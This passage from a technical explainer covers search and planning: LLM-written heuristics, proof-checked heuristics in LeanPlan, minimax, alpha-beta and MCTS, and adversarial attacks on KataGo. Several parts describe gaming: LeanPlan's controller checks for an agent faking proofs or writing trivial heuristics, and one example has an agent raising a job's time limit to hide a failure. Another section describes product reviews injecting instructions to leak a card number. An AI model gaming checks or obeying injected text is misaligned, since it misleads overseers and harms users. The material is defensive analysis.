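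The heuristics guided greedy best-first search on 720 tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition. These tasks were much larger than the training tasks. In Blocksworld, where a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, the largest test task had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in the largest training task. Heuristics written by DeepSeek R1 solved 373 tasks, while a widely used general-purpose heuristic solved 243 in the same planner. In Fast Downward, a much faster planner written in C++, the best traditional heuristic solved 324 and a learned heuristic solved 371. Generating all 200 of the DeepSeek R1 functions cost about six dollars.

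The plans are always valid, unlike many that language models write directly, because the planner itself applies only legal actions and checks that they reach the goal. But the heuristics are not admissible, because they can overestimate the number of actions needed. The Blocksworld function adds one for every misplaced block, plus two for each block on top of it. Suppose four blocks are in a tower and the goal is to have them all on the table. Counting from the top, the three misplaced blocks add 1, 3 and 5, for a total of 9, but the robot needs only six actions to lift and put down three blocks. With this function, A* could return a longer plan than necessary. Greedy search does not guarantee a shortest plan anyway, so Corrêa and colleagues gave up no guarantee by allowing overestimates.

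A generated heuristic can also break completeness if it wrongly assigns an infinite estimate to a state from which the goal is reachable, because many planners discard states with infinite estimates. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) replaces any infinite value with a large finite number, so the planner tries those states last instead of discarding them. The search is then complete whenever the number of states is finite, however poor the heuristic.

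Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman (2025), in *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, extended the approach to problems that are hard to write in PDDL, including a version of Pac-Man. They too looked for any valid plan and preferred informative heuristics to admissible ones. Their best configuration solved 247 of 360 numeric planning tasks, compared with 217 for the best single general-purpose planner. A combination of six existing heuristics solved 295, but its designers had chosen the six using results on the same tasks.

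One way to make generated heuristics admissible is to restrict what the model writes. In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning* (Phung, Drexler and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a program that only chooses which parts of the state each pattern database keeps. Conventional code builds the tables and combines them by cost partitioning, so a poor choice slows the search but can't cause an overestimate. The heuristics matched or beat the best of five baselines in four of seven domains.

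### LeanPlan

*LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, October 2026) lets the model write any heuristic but requires a proof that the heuristic is admissible. The system uses Lean, a programming language that can also express mathematical proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every proof. The theorem here is about a component of the planner, whereas other systems use Lean to test finished proofs of theorems.

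A conventional program first translates the domain's PDDL rules into Lean. A coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol then gets this translation, the training tasks and a library of existing proofs. It writes three things: the heuristic, a proof about it, and a set of yes-or-no checks on the tasks the proof is meant to cover. The proof has to establish two facts about every state that the search can reach:

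- The heuristic is goal-aware, meaning that h(s) = 0 whenever s is a goal state.
- The heuristic is consistent, meaning that h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a leads from s to s′.

These two facts imply, by theorems shared by all domains, that the heuristic is admissible and therefore that any plan A* returns is optimal. The agent compiles its code, runs the planner on the training tasks, and revises the heuristic or the proof when something fails. On average it tried about ten versions per domain, which took 70 minutes and cost $17.30. The proof is about the same code that the planner runs, so there is no separate implementation that might differ from the verified one.

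The heuristic for Miconic, a domain in which a lift carries passengers, shows what such a proof involves. The heuristic is 2W + R + F, where W is the number of passengers still waiting, R is the number riding, and F is the number of floors, other than the current one, where the lift still has to pick up or drop off someone. A waiting passenger needs two more actions (boarding and leaving), a riding passenger needs one, and each floor counted in F needs at least one move.

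Suppose the lift is on floor 1 and one passenger wants to go from floor 2 to floor 3. The estimate is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4. The plan has four actions (moving to floor 2, boarding, moving to floor 3, and leaving), and each lowers the estimate by one, so the initial estimate was exact. To prove consistency, the agent has to show that no action, in any reachable state of any task the checks accept, lowers the estimate by more than one. Testing examples can't prove this because there are infinitely many possible tasks.

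#### What the controller rejects

When the agent finishes, a conventional program called the controller examines the agent's files instead of relying on its report of success. It rejects them if they contain "sorry" or "admit", which let Lean accept an unfinished proof, or "native_decide", which relies on unverified code. It also rejects any new axiom, since an agent could otherwise assume what it was supposed to prove. The controller then rebuilds everything and confirms that the theorems depend only on Lean's standard axioms.

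Further tests stop the agent from making its job too easy. A heuristic that always returns zero is easy to prove admissible, but it gives the search no guidance. The controller therefore requires each candidate to solve at least as many training tasks as Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, and to expand fewer states in total on the tasks that both solve. The agent might also write checks so narrow that the proof covers hardly anything, so the controller requires the checks to accept every training task.

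The checks are necessary because PDDL allows nonsensical tasks. For instance, a Blocksworld file could put two blocks directly on top of the same block, and a heuristic may rely on this never happening. LeanPlan runs the checks before each search and does not use the heuristic if any check fails. The checks revealed an error in the competition's training set, where a tile was listed as clear although a robot was standing on it. The organisers have since corrected the file.

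#### Results against Scorpion

The agent produced a heuristic and an accepted proof for each of the thirteen domains. Pereira and colleagues found that, with a limit of five minutes per task, LeanPlan solved 281 of the 900 competition tasks and Scorpion solved 221. On 270 tasks from three new domains, LeanPlan solved 67 and Scorpion solved 51. These domains were not public before the experiments, so the model can't have seen published heuristics for them.

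Much of the competition gain comes from Spanner, a domain in which a worker who walks past a needed tool can't go back for it. LeanPlan, whose heuristic detects when too few tools remain, solved 72 of the 90 Spanner tasks, while Scorpion solved 30. In the other nine competition domains, LeanPlan solved 209 tasks in total and Scorpion 191. Scorpion solved more tasks than LeanPlan in four of those nine, and one more task in the new domain Cisterns. LeanPlan did relatively well on large tasks. Of the 595 competition tasks with more objects than any training task in their domain, it solved 53 and Scorpion 13.

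Requiring optimal plans still reduces how many tasks a planner can solve. On the eight domains that Corrêa and colleagues used, LeanPlan solves 227 of 720 tasks, compared with their 373. The time limits also differ (theirs was 30 minutes per task), but finding any plan is generally much easier than finding an optimal one and proving that no other plan is better.

#### What the proof leaves out

LeanPlan supports only tasks in which every action counts as one step. It could find the delivery plan with the fewest actions, which uses the lift, but it can't yet handle the original version, in which actions take different amounts of time.

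The guarantee also applies only to tasks that pass the checks. LeanPlan refused 3 of the 1,170 test tasks, all in Cisterns, and Scorpion solved one of these. With more varied training tasks, the controller might have rejected the Cisterns heuristic, and the agent might have written one that covered them.

LeanPlan can't certify that a task is unsolvable. Its heuristics return whole numbers, so it uses 2⁴⁰ in place of infinity and discards any state whose estimate reaches it. The proof shows that a discarded state has no plan with a cost below 2⁴⁰, but doesn't rule out a plan at or above that. So when it runs out of states to search, LeanPlan reports only that it found no plan. That isn't enough for an agent that must establish that a request is impossible before giving up on it.

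The proof does not cover some components, including Lean's kernel and compiler, the program that reads the PDDL files, and the Lean definitions of what PDDL means. An error in any of these could invalidate the result. But they are the same for every domain, so people can examine them once, whereas the agent writes a new heuristic each time.

### Optimal for the stated cost

All of these guarantees concern the costs and actions in the model. In the delivery task, the optimal plan takes the parcel through the hall in eight minutes, while the plan that uses the lift takes nine. If the building is a hospital and the hall is a waiting room, the robot might knock into patients there. But the model's states include only the positions of the robot and the parcel, and its costs include only minutes. The proof that the eight-minute plan is optimal remains correct, because its inequalities don't include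 possible injuries. Pereira and colleagues likewise note that LeanPlan's plans can be unsafe if the PDDL model is inaccurate.

Optimality can even make an omission worse. A planner that accepts any valid plan might return the one that uses the lift, but an optimal planner never will, because the route through the hall is a minute faster.

The designer can correct this by adding a time penalty for carrying a parcel into the hall. A two-minute penalty raises the hall plan's total to ten minutes and makes the lift optimal, but a half-minute penalty raises it only to 8.5 minutes, so the hall plan remains optimal. The planner will apply whatever penalty the designer chooses, but someone has to think of the harm and decide how many minutes it is worth.

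Adding a charge doesn't invalidate an admissible heuristic. The true remaining costs can only rise, so an estimate that was low enough before is still low enough. The same is true when a designer removes an action, which makes it fairly easy to add restrictions to a planner of this kind. Adding a new option, however, can make the heuristic inadmissible. Suppose the hospital installs a faster lift that takes one minute. The whole delivery then takes 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 5 minutes, and the earlier estimate of six is too high. LeanPlan partly guards against this problem by checking that the actions in the PDDL file are exactly the ones the proof covers, but it can't detect a change to the building that nobody has recorded in the file.

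## Evaluating positions in a game tree

The delivery robot is alone in the building, so it can choose a whole plan in advance. A chess player can't, because the opponent makes every second move and may do something unexpected on the first reply. A chess program therefore has to account for every possible reply when it scores each of its moves.

### Minimax

With a perfect evaluator, this would be easy. Shannon gives the example of Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. A short calculation on the pile sizes shows who can force a win, so a machine can play perfectly by looking one move ahead. Every chess position is also either a forced win for one side or a draw, because both players see the whole board and no move depends on chance. But nobody has a practical formula that tells which, so Shannon's program looks ahead to a cutoff and uses an approximate score there:

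1. Generate every position that the two sides can reach in a fixed number of moves.
2. Score these final positions, the leaves of the tree, with high numbers for positions that favour White.
3. Work backwards. Where Black is to move, take the lowest score among the successors. Where White is to move, take the highest.
4. Play the move with the best resulting score.

Step 3 is the backup, which passes scores from later nodes to earlier ones. If White looks one move ahead for each side, the value of the position is the maximum, over White's moves, of the minimum score over Black's replies. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that leads to +1. The order of maximum and minimum matters because Black chooses after seeing White's move.

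### Skipping branches with alpha-beta

Shannon estimated that looking three moves ahead for each side takes about a billion evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. Most of these evaluations can't affect the choice of move. Suppose the program can go left or right, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies on the left score 3 and 5, and the opponent would choose the lower score, so going left is worth 3. The first reply on the right scores 2, so going right is worth at most 2, and the program can skip the second reply.

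Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. As it searches, the program tracks alpha, the highest score it can already force elsewhere (3 in the example), and beta, the lowest score the opponent can already hold it to. When a position's value can no longer fall between them, the program skips the remaining moves there. The final value is guaranteed to match full minimax, whereas the crossword pruning in Tree of Thoughts had no such guarantee.

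How much work this saves depends on the order of the moves. If the program had started on the right, it would have needed to score all four replies. Knuth and Moore showed in 1975 that with b moves in every position and a depth of d, the program scores only b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 leaves in the best case, where the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. The example in *Best-Case Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* has three moves per position and a depth of three, and the program scores 9 + 3 − 1 = 11 of the 27 leaves. With 30 moves per position and three moves by each side, the best case is 53,999 leaves instead of 729 million. A program can therefore look about twice as far ahead for the same work. Programs get reasonably close to this by using the evaluator to sort the moves, so that they try each side's most promising move first.

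Shannon also proposed a riskier way to save work, using a second formula to select which moves to explore. In one experiment he cites, a chess master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon warned that the formula must not reject moves just because they look bad at first, since giving up a piece is sometimes the strongest move. A language model that proposes five next steps is also selecting which options to explore, and it can leave out a good step for the same reason.

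### The horizon effect

Stopping a search at a fixed depth can make a terrible move look good. Suppose the program's queen takes a defended pawn on the last move before the cutoff. With a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9, the score at the cutoff is +1. One move later the opponent takes the queen, and the score is −8. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect.

Shannon pointed out that his evaluation formula makes sense only in fairly quiet positions. He suggested a rough test for unsettled ones, such as whether more pieces attack a piece than defend it, and proposed following a line of play until the position was quiet by that test, up to about ten moves.

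Quiescence search, the usual remedy, works similarly. At the cutoff, the program keeps searching, mainly through captures, until neither side has one worth making. Captures are usually optional, so either side may instead stop and accept the current score. In the example, the opponent can accept +1 or take the queen for −8, so the queen's move scores −8.

This doesn't help when the opponent can do the damage with quiet moves. Suppose the program's bishop, worth 3, is trapped, and the opponent needs a couple of quiet moves to win it. The program can first give away a pawn in a way that forces the opponent to respond immediately. That pushes the loss of the bishop past the search cutoff, so the score is −1 instead of −3. On the next turn, the same calculation favours giving away another pawn. The program still loses the bishop eventually, which leaves it 5 points down instead of 3.

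### When deeper search makes worse decisions

Zuckerman et al. note that deeper search has almost always produced stronger programs in popular games such as chess and checkers. But Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that there are infinitely many game trees in which deeper search makes the choice of move more and more random, unless the search reaches the end of the game.

In the simplest of these trees, every position has two moves and is a forced win for one player. When the choice of move matters, one move keeps the win and the other gives it up, so a random choice is right half the time. The theorem assumes that the evaluator's errors at different positions are independent.

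Suppose the evaluator labels each position "won" or "lost" and is right 90% of the time. A program that looks one move ahead then finds the winning move 90% of the time. This falls to 86% when it looks two moves ahead, 83% for three, 77% for four and 73% for five. When the opponent is to move, a position is won for the program only if both of the opponent's replies leave it winning. The evaluator has to label both resulting positions correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. As errors build up, the program's two options get the same label more often, and it has to pick at random.

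Chess seems to avoid minimax pathology, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, mainly because its positions are less independent of one another. One move usually changes little, so an evaluator that misjudges a position will probably misjudge its neighbours in the same direction. Suppose an evaluator is right about each position 90% of the time, and the label for the opponent's position is right only if both replies are judged correctly. That label would be right 81% of the time if the errors were independent, but 90% if they always occurred together. Chess scores also have many possible values, which may help. *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004) used real numbers for the values of positions, and the pathology usually disappeared. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) found that modelling the evaluator's errors appropriately was enough to remove it.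 Nau concluded that most game trees have some tendency towards pathology, but that other factors usually override it.

The problem can also occur without an opponent. *Thinking Too Much* examines it in pathfinding on maps from commercial computer games, where a single character plans a route. So a designer who gives an agent a larger search budget should measure whether its decisions improve.

### From hand-written scores to trained networks

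Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still followed Shannon's basic design. It combined alpha-beta search, at up to about 200 million positions per second, with an evaluator built from roughly 8,000 features. Engineers and chess experts chose these features and set many of the weights by hand.

Shannon considered a program that would adjust its own weights according to its results, but thought the known methods impractical. Within a decade, Samuel's checkers program was adjusting its own weights. More recently, the chess engine Stockfish replaced its hand-written evaluator with a small neural network but kept its alpha-beta search. AlphaZero learned its evaluator entirely by playing against itself and used a different search method.

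Alpha-beta needs only a number for each leaf, so its correctness proof holds whether that number comes from a formula or a network. But a network is harder to adjust. Shannon observed that changing a few coefficients in his formula would change the machine's style of play. An engineer who wanted fewer weak pawns could raise the penalty for them. A network has no single penalty for weak pawns, so the engineer would have to retrain it or add a separate term to its score.

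### Hidden information and Stratego

Minimax also assumes that both players can see the whole position. In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent sees where they stand but not which pieces they are.

A simple guessing game shows why the ordinary backup fails when information is hidden. One player hides a coin in one hand, and a program guesses which hand, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. If the program searches the two possible positions separately, it finds a winning guess in each and backs up a value of +1. But it can't tell the positions apart, so it has to play the same way in both, and against a sensible opponent the game is worth 0. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) groups positions that a player can't distinguish into an information set. A strategy gives a probability for each move in each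 information set.

Even with this grouping, the program can't solve one part of the game in isolation from the rest. Suppose a coin flip now decides which hand holds the coin, and the hider may cash out before the guess. By cashing out, the hider gains ½ if the coin is in the left hand and loses ½ if it is in the right. The program should then guess "left" 25% of the time. If it guessed "left" more often, the hider could do better by playing on when the coin is in the right hand. If it guessed "left" less often, the hider could do better by playing on when the coin is in the left. Swapping the two cash-out payments changes the correct figure to 75%, even though the game after the hider plays on is unchanged. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) explains that the best strategy in one part of the game may depend on what the opponent could have received in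 another part that play never reached.

One solution is to evaluate a position together with the players' beliefs. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) assigns a value to the combination of what both players can see and, for each player, a probability distribution over what that player might privately know. This is manageable in Texas hold'em poker, where a player has one of 1,326 possible private hands, but Stratego has about 10³³ possible starting arrangements, far too many to list.

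Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*, found a way to search without listing them. Their system, Ataraxos, learned from 163 million games against itself, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026). Notes that chrisg777 (2025) took at a lecture by Sokota describe roughly how it chooses a move:

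1. A network trained to infer the hidden pieces suggests complete boards that fit the game so far.
2. The program plays on from these boards for a number of moves, using its trained move-choosing network.
3. It estimates the chance of winning from the boards it reaches and averages the estimates for each candidate move.
4. It shifts its strategy towards the moves with better averages, with a penalty for moving too far from the original strategy.

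*The Update Equivalence Framework for Decision-Time Planning* describes a general method in which search estimates how good each action is under the current strategy, and a learning rule then updates that strategy. An average over plausible boards therefore replaces Shannon's minimum over replies. The averages depend on how both sides currently play, which is one reason to keep each update small. The result is a probability for each action, because a predictable player is easy to exploit. In Zewe (2026), *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, the researchers note that a bluff is worth less the more the opponent expects it.

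Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. According to AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, the system's strategy stayed fixed, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses from game to game. Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. An earlier system, DeepNash, had reached the top three on a large online Stratego platform. Google DeepMind (2022) trained it through self-play, without a model of the game to search.

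Search isn't always necessary for superhuman play with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained by plain self-play for a real-time strategy game. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

An average over likely boards gives no worst-case guarantee. The closest equivalent in these games is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy secures at least the value of the game on average against any opponent. The match against Niemeijer is good evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit, but it doesn't rule out a weakness he didn't find. Researchers have found such weaknesses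 in superhuman Go programs.

### What minimax guarantees

If minimax gives the current position a value of v, the program can reach a leaf that scores at least v, whatever the opponent does. On the program's turns, minimax backs up the maximum value, so at least one move keeps the value at v or higher. On the opponent's turns, it backs up the minimum, so every reply keeps the value at v or higher. The program can therefore guarantee a score of at least v by choosing such a move on each of its turns until play reaches the search cutoff.

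The strength of minimax's guarantee depends on how accurate the leaf scores are. If every score is within ε of the truth and the root's minimax value is v, the program reaches a leaf truly worth at least v − ε, however deep the tree. This is consistent with Nau's theorem, which concerns how often errors change the choice of move. The bound is not useful when the only labels are "won" and "lost", because a single error can then be as large as the whole difference between winning and losing.

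The guarantee also depends on correct rules and a complete list of the opponent's replies. Leaving out one of the program's own moves can lower v but never raise it, so the program may miss a better option but can still secure v. Leaving out one of the opponent's replies can make v too high. In the alpha-beta example, suppose the second reply on the right scores 9. If the program overlooked the reply that scores 2, it would value the right at 9 and choose it over the left, which is worth 3.

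### Language agents have no opponent nodes

Koh and colleagues' tree search on shopping sites branches only on the agent's own actions, so in game terms every node is a maximizing node.

The search treats websites and users as neutral surroundings, like the hall and the lift in the delivery task. This is reasonable for a site that just does what its buttons say, but not when people can act against the agent. Strangers can write product reviews containing instructions aimed at the agent, such as a request to enter the buyer's card number in a form. A user trying to extract confidential data can adapt each message to the agent's last answer, as Black adapts to White's move.

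For example, an agent buying a lamp can choose between a familiar shop and an unknown seller. The shop is worth 6 points. The unknown seller is worth 9 if its page is honest, but −20 if the page contains instructions that lead the agent to give away the card number. A search that considers only the honest page chooses the unknown seller. Minimax values that seller at −20 and chooses the familiar shop. If 5% of such pages are hostile, averaging values the unknown seller at 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 20 = 7.55 and still chooses it. The hostile share may also rise, because attackers can copy whatever works.

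Adding opponent nodes to the tree is difficult because the possible replies include any text a stranger might write. A program can sample some of them, but if it misses the most harmful one, the backed-up value is too high. If it assumes the worst of every page, the agent may never open an unfamiliar site. Designers can more easily limit the harm a hostile reply can do. If the agent has no access to the card number while it reads strangers' pages, no text on those pages can make it reveal the number, so designers don't have to predict the wording of an attack.

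The cutoff can hide later harm even when nobody is hostile. Suppose an agent deletes some old backups to free up disk space. At the cutoff, the disk has room and every program still runs, so the score is high. The loss appears a month later, when someone needs to restore a file. Quiescence search works in chess because captures are easy to list. A programmer can write similar checks for an agent, such as withholding the final score while a payment is pending or when the agent has deleted the only copy of a file, but each check covers only a kind of delayed harm that somebody anticipated.

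An agent can also postpone a failure, as the chess program did with its trapped bishop. Suppose the evaluator counts the errors a server reports in the hour after a change. If a stuck job would fail after 50 minutes, the agent can keep that error out of the count by raising the job's time limit to two hours, but the job stays stuck.

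## Monte Carlo tree search in games and language agents

Alpha-beta search needs a formula to score the positions at its cutoff. Shannon wrote a usable one for chess, but nobody found a good one for Go. Go also has far more moves per position, roughly 180 compared with about 35 in chess (Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues, 2021, *Monte Carlo Tree Search*). Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) doesn't need such a formula. It grows a tree by repeated sampling, favoring moves that look good or that it has rarely tried.

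### Rollouts in backgammon

Researchers used the sampling part of Monte Carlo tree search before they combined it with a tree. *Learning and Improving Backgammon Strategy* (Galperin, 1994) introduced "rollouts" to improve a program's choice of move. To roll out a candidate move, the program makes it and then plays the game to the end many times with different dice rolls, using one fixed player to choose the moves for both sides. It averages the results and picks the candidate with the best average.

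The fixed player can be quite weak. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (Tesauro and Galperin, 2025) describes experiments from the 1990s in which a simple network lost 0.52 points per game to TD-Gammon, a strong neural-network backgammon program, but only 0.01 points per game when it chose its moves by rollouts. Even a player that moved at random made errors 2.5 times smaller on average once it used rollouts. The side with the better position still tends to win more of the simulated games, even though they are played badly.

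Good candidate moves often differ by only about 0.01 points, so the fixed player had to make around a million moves for each decision. Tesauro and Galperin therefore also tried stopping each simulated game after 7 or 11 steps and using a neural network's estimate of the position reached. This made larger, slower networks practical and cut their errors by a factor of 3.5 to 6.6.

### Four steps of UCT

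A rollout compares only the immediate moves, and every later move comes from the fixed player. MCTS also improves the later moves, because it stores the positions it has visited and uses earlier results to choose among their successors. Rémi Coulom coined its name, according to *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (2024). In 2006, Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, presented the best-known version, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees). The program repeats four steps until it runs out of time:

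1. Selection: start at the root and choose a move at each node by a formula, until the path leaves the stored tree.
2. Expansion: add the new position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: play the game out from there with random or simple moves, or get a score from an evaluator.
4. Backup: add the result to the running average of every move on the path, and raise each visit count by one.

The program then plays the move with the best average result or, in many versions, the most visits. It can stop searching after any iteration and still return a move, which suits a system with a time limit.

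In UCT, the selection formula picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(ln N / n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average result of move a so far, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the current node, and c sets how much the search explores. The signs reverse at the opponent's nodes. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while the search tries others, so no move is permanently abandoned.

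Świechowski and colleagues credit MCTS with taking Go programs from 14 kyu, an average amateur level, to 5 dan, an advanced amateur level.

### Adding a learned prior

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, uses a variant called PUCT:

Q(a) + c P(a) √N / (1 + n(a))

The new term P(a) is a prior, the probability that a trained network gives to move a before any search. Suppose a node has had N = 100 visits and c = 1.5. One visit created the node, and the other 99 went to three moves:

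| Move | Prior | Visits | Average result | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.50 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.15 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.3 | 30 | 0.55 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 10 / 31 ≈ 0.15 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.1 | 9 | 0.40 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 10 / 10 = 0.15 | 0.55 |

The program selects B because B has the higher average result and the bonuses are almost equal, since the visits so far roughly match the priors. If B's average stays at 0.55, the program selects B fourteen times in a row before B's bonus has shrunk enough for it to select A again.

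UCT has no priors, so it would search C more. With c = 0.4, its scores for the same three moves are about 0.61, 0.71 and 0.69. C's score is close to the highest because the program has tried it only nine times. A good prior avoids those extra visits to C, but a bad one can keep the program from finding a strong move. If the network gives a move a prior of zero, the move never gets a bonus, however long the program searches.

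### From AlphaGo to MuZero

AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, combined tree search with two kinds of network. One, trained on human games, supplied the priors. The other estimated who would win from a position, and AlphaGo blended that estimate with the result of a rollout. AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped both the human games and the rollouts and learned only by playing against itself. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

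MuZero, which followed in 2019, looked ahead using a learned transition model instead of the game's rules. The model is a network that takes an internal summary of the situation and an action, then predicts the next summary and any reward. This let MuZero plan in video games, for which it had no exact rules. But the summaries are lists of numbers with no required meaning, so a person inspecting the search tree can read the moves and scores but not the predicted situations. The search can also fail in a new way, by planning through events that the real game would not allow.

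All the programs from AlphaGo Zero on use search to produce their own training data. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure for KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo plays against itself, choosing moves by MCTS. It then trains its network's priors to predict the outcome of the search, and its values to predict the winner of the game.

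In the worked example, suppose the search stops after the fourteen extra visits to B. The three moves now have 60, 44 and 9 visits, or 53%, 39% and 8% of the total, while their priors were 60%, 30% and 10%. Training moves the priors towards the new shares. The next search of a similar position then visits B more often early on, finds better moves with the same number of visits, and provides better training targets. Tesauro and Galperin had already proposed something similar for backgammon, training the network to value a position by the best move that rollouts found.

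After enough of this training, the network plays well without search. KataGo's network alone is about as strong as one of Europe's top 100 players. However, choosing a move this way leaves no tree of alternatives for a person to inspect.

### What convergence promises

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong first move falls to zero as the number of samples grows. The theorem applies to tasks with a fixed maximum length, rewards within known limits, and a simulator that follows the true rules. In a two-player game, UCT's averages also converge to the minimax values, because the search increasingly concentrates on each side's best moves.

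The theorem gives little reassurance about any particular search. After t samples, the chance of error is at most C/tᵏ, where k = (ρ/2)(Δ/36)². Here Δ is the gap in value between the best move and the next best, and C and ρ are constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. If ρ were 2 and the gap were 0.1, k would be about 0.000008, and going from one sample to 10¹⁰⁰ would lower the bound by about 0.2%.

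UCT usually does far better than this. On random game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that it settled on the correct move after about as many leaf evaluations as alpha-beta. But it does terribly on some trees. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014; first appeared in 2007) describes one. Suppose there are ten decisions in a row, and at each the program can stop or continue. Stopping gives a reward of 0.9 at the first decision, 0.8 at the second and so on down to 0 at the tenth, while continuing every time gives 1. When UCT stops immediately, it gets 0.9. When it continues, it soon stops at a later decision and gets less, so continuing looks worse and UCT rarely tries it.

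Coquelin and Munos calculated how long such a search takes to find the reward of 1. A version of UCT that explores more than the original needs at least 10¹⁵⁶⁸³⁷ attempts on a tree with twenty decisions. Their bound for the original grows even faster with depth. They also designed a version with a much better worst case, but its cautious exploration wastes time on easy trees.

This problem occurs naturally in chess. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studied "search traps", moves after which the opponent can force a win within a few turns. A level-5 trap allows a forced win within five moves, counting both sides' moves. About 12% of the grandmaster games it examined contained a trap of level 5 or less after 47 moves, counted the same way.

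A move into a trap should score close to −1, which means a certain loss. In one position with a level-5 trap, UCT gave the losing move −0.066, almost the same as the −0.056 it gave its top-ranked move. The score stayed too high even when the search started inside the trap and examined ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT did identify level-3 traps.

UCT can miss a forced loss partly because it averages results. If the opponent has 30 replies and one wins by force, minimax backs up the loss as soon as it finds it. UCT's average still includes the harmless replies until most of the visits go to the winning one, which may also look harmless until the search finds the right continuation. Ramanujan and colleagues consider such traps very unlikely in Go, where total territory usually decides the game. This helps explain why UCT succeeded there first.

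A better evaluator was not enough to fix this at the time. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) replaced the rollouts with a chess program's scoring formula. After 50,000 iterations, UCT was only about as strong as a minimax search looking two moves ahead. AlphaZero later played superhuman chess using MCTS with a far better evaluator and prior, both learned. Its success is strong evidence that it plays typical chess positions well, but the convergence theorem does not guarantee that it avoids every trap.

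### Attacks on KataGo

A superhuman program can also lose to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained a network to beat one fixed version of KataGo. The attacker had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could query KataGo's network and used those queries to predict KataGo's replies during its own search. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

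The attacker's first successful strategy tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked it with a fixed rule about when KataGo may pass, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 test games. So they trained a new attacker against the protected version. This one lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It is otherwise weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat it.

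KataGo often predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until about a move before its opponent captures the ring of stones. More search helps only slowly, because the network makes the same error in most of the positions the search reaches, and averaging can't remove a shared error. The prediction becomes accurate only when the search gets close to the capture.

The table shows how often new attackers won. A visit is one pass of KataGo's search, and 4,096 visits per move already make it much stronger than the best humans. The last four rows cover later defences that Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*.

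| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1,000,000 | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Similar program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

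The attacker won 36 of 50 games even against an opponent that used ten million visits per move, which takes more than an hour on good consumer hardware. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

The defences worked well against known attacks. KataGo's developer added ring positions to a small share of its training games, and the original attacker stopped winning. But Tseng and colleagues retrained attackers that beat the new versions, and also found a different attack in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. That attack won 91% of games at 512 visits per move.

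Tseng and colleagues also alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. The final defender beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's training computation won 81% of games when the defender used 512 visits, and only 4% when it used 4,096. So search can be a useful defence when the network's blind spot is narrow enough, although another attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

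Replacing KataGo's usual network with a transformer, the type used in language models, did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays itself may rarely form the kind of rings an attacker would provoke, so its training seldom corrects the mistake.

### MCTS with a language model

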